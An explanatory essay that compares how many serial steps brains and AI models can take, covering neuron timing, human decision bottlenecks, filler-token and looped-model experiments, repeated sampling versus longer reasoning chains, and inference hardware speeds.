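Neurons busy with a task fire much faster than average. Lennie cites recordings from monkeys in which neurons briefly reached 100 spikes a second, and Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* reports that the cells researchers typically record in human patients fire tens to hundreds of times a second. Because the average is still very low, only a few neurons can be busy at once. Lennie treated ten spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal and calculated that the energy supply allows one cortical neuron in 312 to send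 such a signal at any moment, or about 60 million neurons by his figure of 19 billion in the cortex.

The brain therefore does less in parallel than its number of parts suggests. At Lennie's average firing rate, and with his estimate of 17,500 synapses per neuron, the cortex handles about 5 × 10^13 synaptic signals a second. The thought experiment's upper figure of 2 × 10^16 is nearly 400 times higher.

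The delay between one neuron's spike and the next neuron's limits how many steps the brain can take in a row. The average firing rate doesn't, because each neuron in a chain has to fire only once. A message can pass down a line of 100 people in a few minutes even if each of them speaks only once a day. If the average rate were the limit, half a second would usually be too short for even one step, since a neuron that averages 0.16 spikes a second stays silent through more than nine out of ten half-second intervals. The peak rate of 200 Hz limits how soon the same neuron can take part again, so for a chain that uses a different neuron at each step, it is only a proxy for the delay.

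### Timing a glance

The delay varies from one path to another, and the brain has no common clock to make it uniform. Counting steps in a brain therefore means adding up the delays along a path.

Researchers can measure part of that path for vision. *The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, responded 41 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The shortest route to that area runs through five cells: a light receptor, two more cells in the retina, a relay cell deep in the brain and a neuron in the cortex. That is about eight milliseconds per cell, which would allow about 62 steps in half a second instead of 100. Later cells may be quicker, because light receptors are slow. Zheng and Meister estimate that a receptor's signal can change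 only about 20 times a second.

Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot timed human recognition in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996). They flashed previously unseen photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked participants to release a button if the picture contained an animal. People got about 94 per cent right and typically took about 450 milliseconds. That time includes moving the hand, so they also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The recordings for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the flash. At eight milliseconds per cell, 150 milliseconds is enough time for about 19 neurons in a row, or 30 at the thought experiment's five milliseconds.

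The two sets of photographs might have differed in some simple way, such as colour, that a brain could register without recognising anything. Rufin VanRullen and Thorpe tested this in 2001 by having people look for animals in one task and vehicles in another, so that the same photographs were targets in one task and non-targets in the other. They found some earlier differences in brain activity that depended only on the kind of picture, but the difference between targets and non-targets still appeared at about 150 milliseconds. The task required only a coarse decision, and naming the particular animal may take longer.

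Some pictures also need more processing than others. In *Evidence that Recurrent Circuits Are Critical to the Ventral Stream's Execution of Core Object Recognition Behavior* (2019), Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues collected pictures of objects that people and monkeys recognised but that artificial networks of the time, which passed signals only forwards, tended to get wrong. They then recorded from neurons late in the monkeys' visual pathway. Activity that identified the object appeared about 30 milliseconds later for these pictures than for ones the networks also got right.

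Kar and colleagues took the delay as evidence of recurrent processing, in which signals loop back through cells that have already processed them. The delay alone could have other causes, but they also found that deeper networks and networks with loops matched the later activity better. At eight milliseconds per step, the extra 30 milliseconds allow only about four more steps, so even the hard pictures need only a short series of steps.

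### The depth of a single neuron

All these counts treat a neuron's response as one step. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how simple that response is in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict this accurately. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated synapses, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

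If each neuron's response counts as eight layers of computation, the 62 steps in half a second become about 500, and 100 steps become 800. That increase is too small to overturn the hundred-step rule.

Eight may overstate the number of operations a neuron performs in sequence. The networks imitated a simulation, not a living cell, and an eight-layer network can imitate a neuron that doesn't perform eight operations in sequence. A network made of different units might need fewer layers. Some of the layers probably do correspond to sequential steps in the neuron, because a branch of the cell can respond strongly to a cluster of inputs before the signal reaches the cell body. But each such response takes milliseconds, so a neuron has no time to fit thousands of them in sequence into a single step.

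The experiment matters more for estimates of total work. One of the successful networks had seven layers of 128 units each, so it used about 900 artificial units to model a cell that the simple picture treats as one unit.

### One decision at a time

People doing two things at once run into a much tighter limit than the delay between neurons. In a standard experiment, a person has to respond to two signals as fast as possible, for example by pressing a key when a tone sounds and naming the colour of a patch when it appears. The tasks use different senses and muscles, and neither depends on the other, but if the second signal arrives while the person is still busy with the first, the second response comes late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

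The size of the delay helps show which part of the task is serial. Suppose that in each task a person takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to carry it out, and the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first. If people can perceive and move in parallel but can choose only one response at a time, the second response will be 150 milliseconds late. If they have to finish the whole first task before starting the second, it will be 350 milliseconds late.

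Another way to test whether choosing is the bottleneck is to blur the second signal so that it takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive. If choosing is the bottleneck, the blurring would not delay the second response, because the extra time would overlap with a wait that happens anyway. Zylberberg and colleagues had earlier simulated a network of spiking neurons that processes sensory input in parallel but selects responses one at a time. They report that it closely reproduces people's response times and errors in a wide range of such experiments.

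The brain only approximately takes one step at a time. When people add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5, they seem to begin comparing before they have finished adding. On some accounts, one operation dominates at any moment while others continue more slowly.

Zylberberg and colleagues proposed a way for a parallel brain to produce serial thought. They borrowed the idea of a "production" from earlier theories of the mind. A production is a rule that pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the dots in the middle are moving up, look at the dots above". Each step then goes as follows:

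1. Neurons for the senses and for memory send signals to many productions at once.
2. For each production, a group of neurons gradually becomes more active as evidence for it builds up. The groups inhibit one another.
3. The first group to reach a threshold wins, and its result spreads widely through the brain.
4. That result starts a movement, shifts attention or changes what is in memory, and the competition begins again from the new state.

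Millions of neurons can work at the same time within a step, but the steps come one after another because each competition has one winner, and the winner changes the conditions for the next competition. The threshold also helps with von Neumann's worry about errors building up in a long calculation. It turns a noisy total into a definite choice, so small errors in one step don't carry over into the next, although a wrong choice still can.

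Zylberberg and colleagues estimated that each step takes 100 to 250 milliseconds, and conjectured that the brain compensates for this slowness by working in parallel within each step. The monkey experiment supports an estimate of about that size. The monkeys had to follow a curve from the centre of the screen to a coloured marker, then find a disc of the same colour. Activity for the correct curve rose in the primary visual cortex after 192 milliseconds, and activity for the correct disc rose after 435. The result of the search therefore began to appear 243 milliseconds after the result of the tracing. The monkeys couldn't start the search until they had followed the curve, because they didn't yet know which colour to look for.

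Even the tracing probably involved a chain of smaller steps. In Zylberberg and colleagues' account, activity spreads along the curve between neighbouring neurons, much as labels spread through Hillis's network. If so, a longer curve would take longer to follow.

Their framework is a hypothesis about how the parts fit together. When they published it, few experiments had recorded neurons while one mental operation passed its result to the next. They listed as an open question how the brain learns sequences of productions.

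### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister measured the same slow level of thought by its output. They counted the possible outcomes a person chooses between, converted that number to bits and divided by the time taken. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One champion inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Specifying the order of a shuffled pack of cards takes 226 bits, and the record holder memorised a pack in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second.

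The figure of ten bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's examples range from about five bits a second for memorising strings of 0s and 1s to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects at a glance. In the recognition experiment, people saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two of them. If each name is one of a thousand common nouns, that is about 20 bits in half a second, or 40 bits a second.

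The estimate for the input side starts with the cones, the receptors that people use to see in daylight. A cone's voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts, with about one millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times a second. By a standard formula for noisy channels, a cone can carry about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in one eye can carry about 1.6 billion bits a second.

That is the most the cones could send, and the figure depends on where along the path you measure. The million fibres leaving the eye carry at most about 100 million bits a second, if each fires 50 times a second and each spike carries two bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate of ten million bits a second, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. Even on that lowest estimate, the eye sends out a million times as much information as reaches the typist's keys.

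The output figure has drawn more criticism. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but small variations in how the finger lands do not. The rate therefore depends on how the experimenter defines the task.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarises a published comment in which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argued that this control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

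Zheng and Meister had considered unconscious processing, but mainly as something that might store information in the brain. They discussed kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains learned only about two bits even if they adapted perfectly to seeing a 40-degree range of orientations instead of 180. This example answers a claim about memory, but it doesn't show how much information a person uses to stay upright, so it doesn't answer Sauerbrei's objection. Sauerbrei did accept the low figure for conscious tasks and called the argument for it "pretty airtight".

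If a deliberate step takes 200 milliseconds, ten bits a second is two bits a step, enough to choose between four options. A choice can take far more computation than its number of bits suggests. For example, someone who spends an hour working out whether a statement is true or false produces a single bit.

A shortage of neurons doesn't explain why people make these choices one at a time. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated decision circuit of just 2,000 neurons that reproduces many findings from experiments on monkeys. Hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Energy doesn't seem to explain it either, since Lennie's energy budget allows 60 million neurons to be strongly active, enough for 30,000 such circuits. Lennie wrote that the scarcity of spikes limits total activity, not the number of tasks.

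Zheng and Meister suggest that the limit is a leftover from evolution. The first brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time. If thinking reuses the same machinery, it would also follow one path at a time. This is plausible but hard to test. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't think many thoughts in parallel.

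### From a glance to a day's work

The hundred-step rule limits only quick acts. At 200 Hz, the brain could take nearly 5.8 million steps in a row during eight hours of thought. The table also shows the count at eight milliseconds per cell, as measured along the path to the monkeys' visual cortex, and the number of deliberate steps at 200 milliseconds each.

| Length of the act | Neural steps at 5 ms | Neural steps at 8 ms | Deliberate steps at 200 ms |
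|---|---|---|---|
| 150 milliseconds | 30 | 19 | Less than 1 |
| Half a second | 100 | 62 | 2 or 3 |
| 10 seconds | 2,000 | 1,250 | 50 |
| An hour | 720,000 | 450,000 | 18,000 |
| Eight hours | 5.76 million | 3.6 million | 144,000 |

These are upper limits on depth, and a real train of thought may be much shallower. Someone who forgets an intermediate result and has to work it out again uses time without lengthening the chain, and someone whose mind wanders for ten minutes loses 3,000 deliberate steps.

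Up to about 200 milliseconds, the brain is best described as a parallel machine that takes a few dozen steps. Over seconds and hours, deliberate thought is mostly serial, but each thought in the sequence is a parallel computation 25 to 40 neural steps deep. This resembles a language model writing out a chain of thought. Seeing, hearing and keeping one's balance continue in parallel the whole time.

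People solve some problems with more serial steps than the problems require. Chess players follow one line of moves at a time, but Zheng and Meister note that a player who could examine all the lines at once would have a powerful advantage. If each move takes one 200-millisecond step, a player who examines 100 six-move lines one after another needs two minutes, while one who examines them all at once needs only 1.2 seconds. The second player would still have to take the six moves of each line in order, unless they had learned to judge the position without playing them out.

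## What AI systems gain from longer chains and from wider search

Until 2017, most leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update an internal state after each token. The state after token 1,000 depends on the state after token 999, so the chain of steps is at least as long as the text. Researchers at Google then introduced the transformer, which processes all positions at once during training. This suited chips that do many operations at the same time, so developers could train on far more text. But the number of serial steps in a single pass no longer grew with the length of the text. According to Liu and colleagues, a recurrent network can solve inherently serial problems but is hard to run in parallel, while a single pass through a transformer is easy to run in parallel but can't solve those problems.

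Developers have since restored some of the serial depth, mainly by training models to write long chains of thought. This lets researchers make a model's computation wider or deeper and see which helps, an experiment they can't run on a human brain.

### How much fits into one pass

The most direct test is to make the model answer at once, without written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) applied this measure to maths problems that models had to answer without a chain of thought. He found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months. The figure in minutes is rough because the human times are estimates. Greenblatt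 explained on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that he had asked Opus 4.5 itself how long a typical entrant in a school maths contest would need.

In June 2026, Redwood Research extended the work to 43 sets of questions from different fields. Without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. Redwood's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that this time horizon has grown about half as fast as the one METR first reported for software tasks, which doubled every 182 days when models could write out their reasoning. Over two years, the slower rate gives a fourfold increase and the faster rate a sixteenfold one. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Redwood attributes most of the gains since then to written reasoning. METR also used different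 kinds of tasks, so written reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

Three minutes' worth of human work is still a lot for one pass. In that time a person could take 36,000 neural steps at 200 Hz, or 900 deliberate steps of 200 milliseconds each. A model with 100 layers takes 100 layer-steps in one pass, each a handful of operations deep. On many of these questions, people seem to take far more steps in a row than a wide enough machine would need. Memory explains part of the difference, because a model can recall an answer that a person would have to work out. Redwood acknowledges that its benchmarks include some factual recall, though it thinks the overall figure mostly reflects reasoning.

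### Dots in place of reasoning

A chain of thought may improve a model's answers by adding depth to the computation or by adding positions to calculate in. Researchers can separate the two effects by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Like the blank tokens mentioned earlier, dots add positions but no depth. The next input is always another dot, so no result from the top layer returns to the bottom layer for further processing.

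Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found a task where dots can replace written reasoning. The model is given a list of numbers and has to say whether it contains three whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 triples. Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With dots it reached perfect accuracy. Without them it fell further behind as the lists grew to 12 numbers, even with five times as many training steps.

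Dots help with this task because it splits into parts that the model can work on in parallel. The model can add one pair of numbers at each dot, and a list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether a third number brings that pair to the required total, and at the final position it can check whether there was a match at any dot. In a second task, the information needed to decode the numbers came only at the end of the list, and adding filler after that point raised the model's accuracy to 94 per cent.

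To learn these methods, the model needed worked examples that laid out the calculation in parallel form. When Pfau and colleagues instead trained it on chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, it did not learn to use the dots well.

Commercial models of that period, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary questions. Some later models do gain from it, although nobody trained them to. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short problems with a clear intermediate result, such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. The table gives accuracy without filler and then with it.

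| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name that the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a small system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Counting from one or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since a transformer of this kind can't look ahead to a question it hasn't reached. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, could write its own filler. When Brauer and colleagues told it not to reason in words, it often counted to 25 instead, and its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 to 46 per cent.

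Adding two facts seems to require a further step after recalling them, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether the gains came from extra depth by decoding the model's internal state at each dot and each layer. The first fact appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were still present but the sum was missing.

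The researchers then took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts and swapped the states the model had stored at the dots. With 100 dots, the model gave the other question's answer 13 per cent of the time, so it was using the information in those states.

On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order with dots as without them, from lower layers to higher ones, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots gave the model more room to compute at each layer but did not add layers.

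### Running the layers again

Looped models run the same block of layers several times before producing each token, which adds depth without lengthening the output. Running a four-layer block 50 times makes a chain of 200 layer-steps for every token.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes an early large looped model, Huginn-3.5B, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues built in 2025. They trained its 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It did better on reasoning benchmarks when it ran more loops, up to 50, at which point it used about as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. Using similar computation doesn't mean that it matched the larger model in ability, and a model with 14 times as many parameters can store many more facts.

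A looped model can learn to use its extra depth without special examples of written reasoning. But each loop can start only after the previous one finishes, so 50 loops take about 50 times as long as one pass through the block. The usual way of storing intermediate results also takes 50 times as much memory, which can be too much for a phone or laptop.

Running more loops also does not reliably improve a model's answers. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes this unreliability and looks for its cause in how the model's internal state changes from one loop to the next. A deeper computation helps only if training has taught the model to make good use of the later steps.

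### The arithmetic of trying again

The simplest way to make a system wider is to ask the same question several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 10 per cent, 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of including a success. More attempts don't help when p is zero, and when p is 0.1 per cent, 20 attempts have only a 2 per cent chance of including a success and it takes about 700 to get an even chance.

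An average score can hide which of these cases applies. A model that scores 10 per cent on an exam may have a 10 per cent chance of solving each question, or it may always solve one question in ten and never solve the rest. With 20 attempts at each question, the first model would solve about 88 per cent of the questions at least once, while the second would still solve only 10 per cent. Real models fall somewhere in between. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation, so the gains level off.

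The system also has to recognise a correct answer when it has one. If the attempts are computer programs, it can run them on test cases. When no such check is available, a common method is to submit the most frequent answer. This kind of voting can work even if only 40 per cent of the attempts are right, as long as the wrong answers differ. But if half the attempts give the same wrong answer, extra attempts only make the system more likely to submit it.

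Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much systems lose when they choose among their own attempts. They gave 100 programming problems to five fairly cheap models, for a total of 500 model-problem pairs. The models solved 419 with a single attempt, and with three attempts, at least one program was correct in 457 cases. But when each model read its own three programs and picked one to submit, only 376 submissions were correct, fewer than with a single attempt.

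Much of that loss occurred because the picking stage often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most of the example tests supplied with the problem raised it to 453, nearly the highest total possible from those attempts. The maths problems had no tests to run. One model, Qwen3-Next, found a correct answer to 38 of 60 problems but picked it only 30 times, one fewer than it solved with a single attempt.

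### One long chain against many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that is very hard to solve in short attempts. The model gets a jumbled list of the links in two separate mazes and has to say which of two end points is in the same maze as the starting point. Crossing a maze means passing through a series of junctions. At each junction, a short path and a long path both lead to the next one, and a third path is a dead end.

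One small four-layer transformer was trained for this task on examples that gave only the shortest route. Another was trained on records of a complete search, including the wrong turns. On mazes with five junctions, the model trained on searches was right every time. The shortest-route model never produced a valid route, because it couldn't identify the shortest path from a junction and had to guess.

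The chance of guessing correctly is one in three at the first junction and one in four at each later one, where the other path back is also open. The chance of guessing correctly at all five junctions is therefore 1 in 768, so an even chance of at least one success requires about 530 short attempts. The search succeeds in a single chain of at most 51 points. With ten junctions, the search visits at most 101 points, while the same even chance requires about 545,000 short attempts.

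Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in three much larger reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, on a maze with two junctions. The models needed chains of roughly a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than chance, partly because they used many tokens to describe their plan. With shorter chains, voting over many attempts hardly helped.

A simpler case they analysed shows why. Suppose each maze is a string of points, and the solver can only look up a point's neighbours. If it stops after covering less than about half of a string, its answer is right exactly half the time, and taking a vote among many such answers does no better.

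These experiments are evidence against many short, independent attempts, which are only one way to use width. The mazes are not inherently serial. The doubling method for finding routes, which keeps a table of distances between every pair of points, would need only about six rounds for a maze of 51 points, because each round builds on everything found in the previous one. Independent attempts share nothing, so hundreds of them repeat the same wrong turns at the first junction. Workers who divided up the paths and shared what they found would do much better with the same number of steps.

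Training can also lead a model to produce longer chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model trained on direct, though not always shortest, routes through mazes and repeatedly retrained it on its own successful attempts. After four rounds, the share of its answers that were valid on three-junction mazes had risen from 21 to 92 per cent, and its chains had grown longer. In some of its successful attempts, the model had backed out of a wrong turn, which none of its original examples had shown.

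### Equal budgets, opposite results

Results on ordinary exam questions conflict over how best to use a fixed number of tokens. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) had five open models either make several separate attempts and vote, or revise one attempt several times. Revision did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on a 2025 maths contest for strong school students, where Qwen3-235B, given six attempts' worth of tokens, solved 23 of 30 problems by revising and nine by voting.

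Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested three small reasoning models with at most eight billion parameters, and made them reason for longer by replacing each stop signal with the word "Wait". On school word problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82 to 87 per cent as its reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, but fell to 70 per cent by 16,000 tokens. When they instead used the 16,000 tokens, enough for roughly 40 attempts of ordinary length, on separate attempts and a vote, accuracy reached about 92 per cent.

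Both studies matched the number of tokens, but they differed in how much a single attempt could do. Sharma and Chopra capped each attempt at 4,096 tokens, which may be too few for a hard contest problem. Voting among unfinished attempts helps little, while a model that revises can continue from where it stopped. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, 385 tokens were already enough for most of the problems, so forcing the model to reason longer could add little. They also found that the extra reasoning made the model's answers more varied, which can improve the chance of hitting the right answer at first but later scatters the guesses too widely.

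A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a system has 16,000 tokens to spend and can recognise a correct answer.

| Tokens per attempt | Number of attempts | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 20% | 83% |
| 16,000 | 1 | 60% | 60% |

Lengthening chains from 500 to 2,000 tokens is by far the better use of compute. Beyond that, making more attempts is better. The short attempts in the mazes resemble the first row of the table, and Ghosal and colleagues' longest chains resemble the last. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that extra attempts became more efficient once the chains were long enough. The best length depends on the problem, so a study's choice of questions and token limits can favour either longer chains or more attempts.

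The effect of revision also depends on the model's starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues calculate that if a model starts with accuracy p, corrects a share r of its wrong answers and changes a share d of its right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − p)r − pd. Suppose r is 10 per cent and d is 5 per cent. Revision then adds 2.5 points on a hard exam where the model starts at 50 per cent, but takes away 3.5 points on an easy one where it starts at 90 per cent.

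Other studies have found that long chains often end in wrong answers. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled many answers to each question. On maths benchmarks, the answer with the shortest chain was on average 2 to 16 percentage points more likely to be right than one picked at random, while answers with the longest chains did worse than random ones. This doesn't show that cutting a chain short would improve the answer, because models tend to write more when their reasoning has gone wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that on several contest problems, accuracy first rose as the reasoning got longer and then fell.

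Longer chains help least when the model lacks a fact it needs. Someone who has never learned a composer's date of birth won't find it by thinking for an hour, though she may convince herself that a guess is right. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that extra reasoning can make models less accurate on such questions. Repeated attempts don't supply the missing fact either, but a web search might.

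### Agents that act

An agent is a system in which a model takes actions, such as searching the web or operating software, and reacts to the results. Running several attempts at once suits searching, because one attempt can follow a lead that another missed. *ParallelMuse* (2025) describes a two-stage method in which a system explores many paths and then produces one answer. It reports that independent and partial attempts generally work better than a more structured search when there is a lot to explore.

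The second stage, which turns the attempts into one answer, is again a bottleneck. Picking one attempt's answer is quick but often biased. Merging the attempts is steadier, but the system has to work out which intermediate reasoning mattered. Merging also adds serial depth, because it can't start until the attempts have finished.

Wider search is harder to use when actions can't be undone. A programmer can discard a failed program, but an agent can't unsend an email. In Yang and colleagues' agent tasks, models therefore drafted several plans but carried out only one. In a separate condition, the agent reviewed its own work after every two turns. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single ordinary attempt.

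| Task | Two attempts or plans | Several attempts or plans, with up to four times the tokens | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Tasks in everyday apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 0 | 0 | −5.0 |

The 8.6-point loss in programming occurred because the picking stage often returned nothing. Using the first available program as a fallback turns the loss into a 3.6-point gain. The revision column covers only two models.

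In the tests on everyday apps, one model failed at some stage of the procedure in up to 159 of 160 tasks, often before it carried out any plan, so its scores are weak evidence about the value of having several plans. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which coped better with the procedure, completed 78 tasks in the ordinary way and 82 with two plans. When it reviewed its own work every two turns, it completed only 55. That result counts against the simple view that longer chains are better, since the reviews added steps that depended on earlier ones and made the agent worse.

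Yang and colleagues also compared the cheaper models with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each question once. Opus solved 57 of the 60 maths problems at an average cost of about 10 cents. The best system built from the cheaper models made several attempts and solved 52, at about 18 cents a problem at full price. In the everyday apps, Opus completed 148 tasks, and none of the other systems completed more than 82. In programming, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with a single attempt, so extra computation could have solved at most one more. These results show that extra attempts often can't make up for a weaker model, but they leave open whether depth is necessary, because Opus may itself use a longer chain within its one answer.

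Token counts and prices also don't measure waiting time. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that many quick parallel attempts without a long chain of thought could beat one full chain and finish much sooner. In image generation, *UniT* (2026) found that a sequence of four images, each refining the one before, scored as well as the best of ten separate images. The sequence takes 2.5 times less computation. But with enough free chips, all ten separate images can be made in the time it takes to make one, while the sequence takes four times as long.

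## How fast silicon can take steps in a row

The time a machine takes for a chain of thought depends on how soon it can finish one step and start the next. Any step that matters in a language model takes far longer than a clock cycle, so silicon's speed advantage over neurons is smaller than the factor of ten million implied by clock rates.

### From clock cycles to tokens

In his 2024 post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil added up the delays in the A100, an Nvidia AI chip that runs at 1.41 GHz. The chip has to fetch two numbers before it can multiply them. Reading from its nearest cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. A language model works mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Including all the delays, the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles,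 for even a tiny matrix multiplication. One big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 cycles.

Erdil then counted how many of these multiplications must run one after another. A typical model had about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications in a row. He assumed that attention ran in parallel with them. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model could generate at most 50 tokens a second for any one user. The chip could serve many other users in the same 20 milliseconds, but it couldn't start a user's next token until it had finished the previous one.

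The 100 microseconds is partly the result of operators trying to save money. A chip can read one of the model's weights, or parameters, from memory once and use it for many users, so operators prefer large multiplications that keep the chip busy. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows 1,100 tokens a second. An A100 could not run a large model that fast, because reading the weights takes too long. That delay comes from moving data, so a chip that moves the data a shorter distance can reduce it.

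### Chips built for short delays

Erdil's figure is still close to the ordinary speed of leading models. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's most capable model at the time, at up to 750 tokens a second. It gives this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports 68 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and about 170 in a more expensive fast mode.

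Specialised chips exceeded that figure early. Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, reported 450 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion parameters running on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras, which also supplies the hardware for OpenAI's fast mode, makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. On an ordinary AI chip, most of the weights sit in separate memory and must move to the processor for every token. Cerebras (2026) puts 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer itself, beside 900,000 small cores. At the stated speed of 21 petabytes a second, the cores can read all of that memory in about two microseconds.

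Adding more ordinary chips speeds up a model only to a point. If engineers split each layer across several chips, the chips have to combine their results before the next layer can start. Each added chip leaves less arithmetic for the others but makes combining the results slower, and eventually this delay outweighs the time saved. Cerebras instead gives each wafer its own group of layers, and only the intermediate results travel between wafers.

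NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX rack reduces the same delay in a different way. It has 256 chips with a total of 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory. A transfer between chips normally starts with a fixed wait while the system picks a link and settles conflicts. On the LPX, software schedules every transfer to the exact clock cycle before the job begins, which removes most of that wait. The rack ran Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, at 3,431 tokens a second. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* cautions that this result came from a private test system, while the competing figures came from services with real customers.

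The hardware is expensive, but many users can share it. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), about 20 wafer systems are needed to run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second. A Cerebras executive explained that while one user's token is in layer 40 of the model, another's can be in layer 39. He said the company's prices are in the middle to upper range of what services on ordinary AI chips charge.

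Some systems now use different chips for the parallel and serial parts of running a language model. Cerebras and Nvidia announced a design in which Nvidia's chips process the whole prompt at once and Cerebras wafers generate the answer token by token.

### Layers and ticks

Suppose a model has 100 layers and writes 100 tokens a second. Each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start, so the model completes 10,000 layers in a row each second. A brain at 200 Hz has time for 200 steps in a row. By this count the model is 50 times faster than the brain, whereas the chip's clock rate is ten million times higher.

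The table repeats the calculation with measured and advertised speeds, using 100 layers for every model and one token per pass. A model with 60 layers would have a 40 per cent smaller lead.

| Model | Tokens per second | Layers in a row per second | Lead over 200 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for 2024 | 50 | 5,000 | 25 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | About 54 | 5,400 | 27 times |
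| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | 6,800 | 34 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 75,000 | 375 times |
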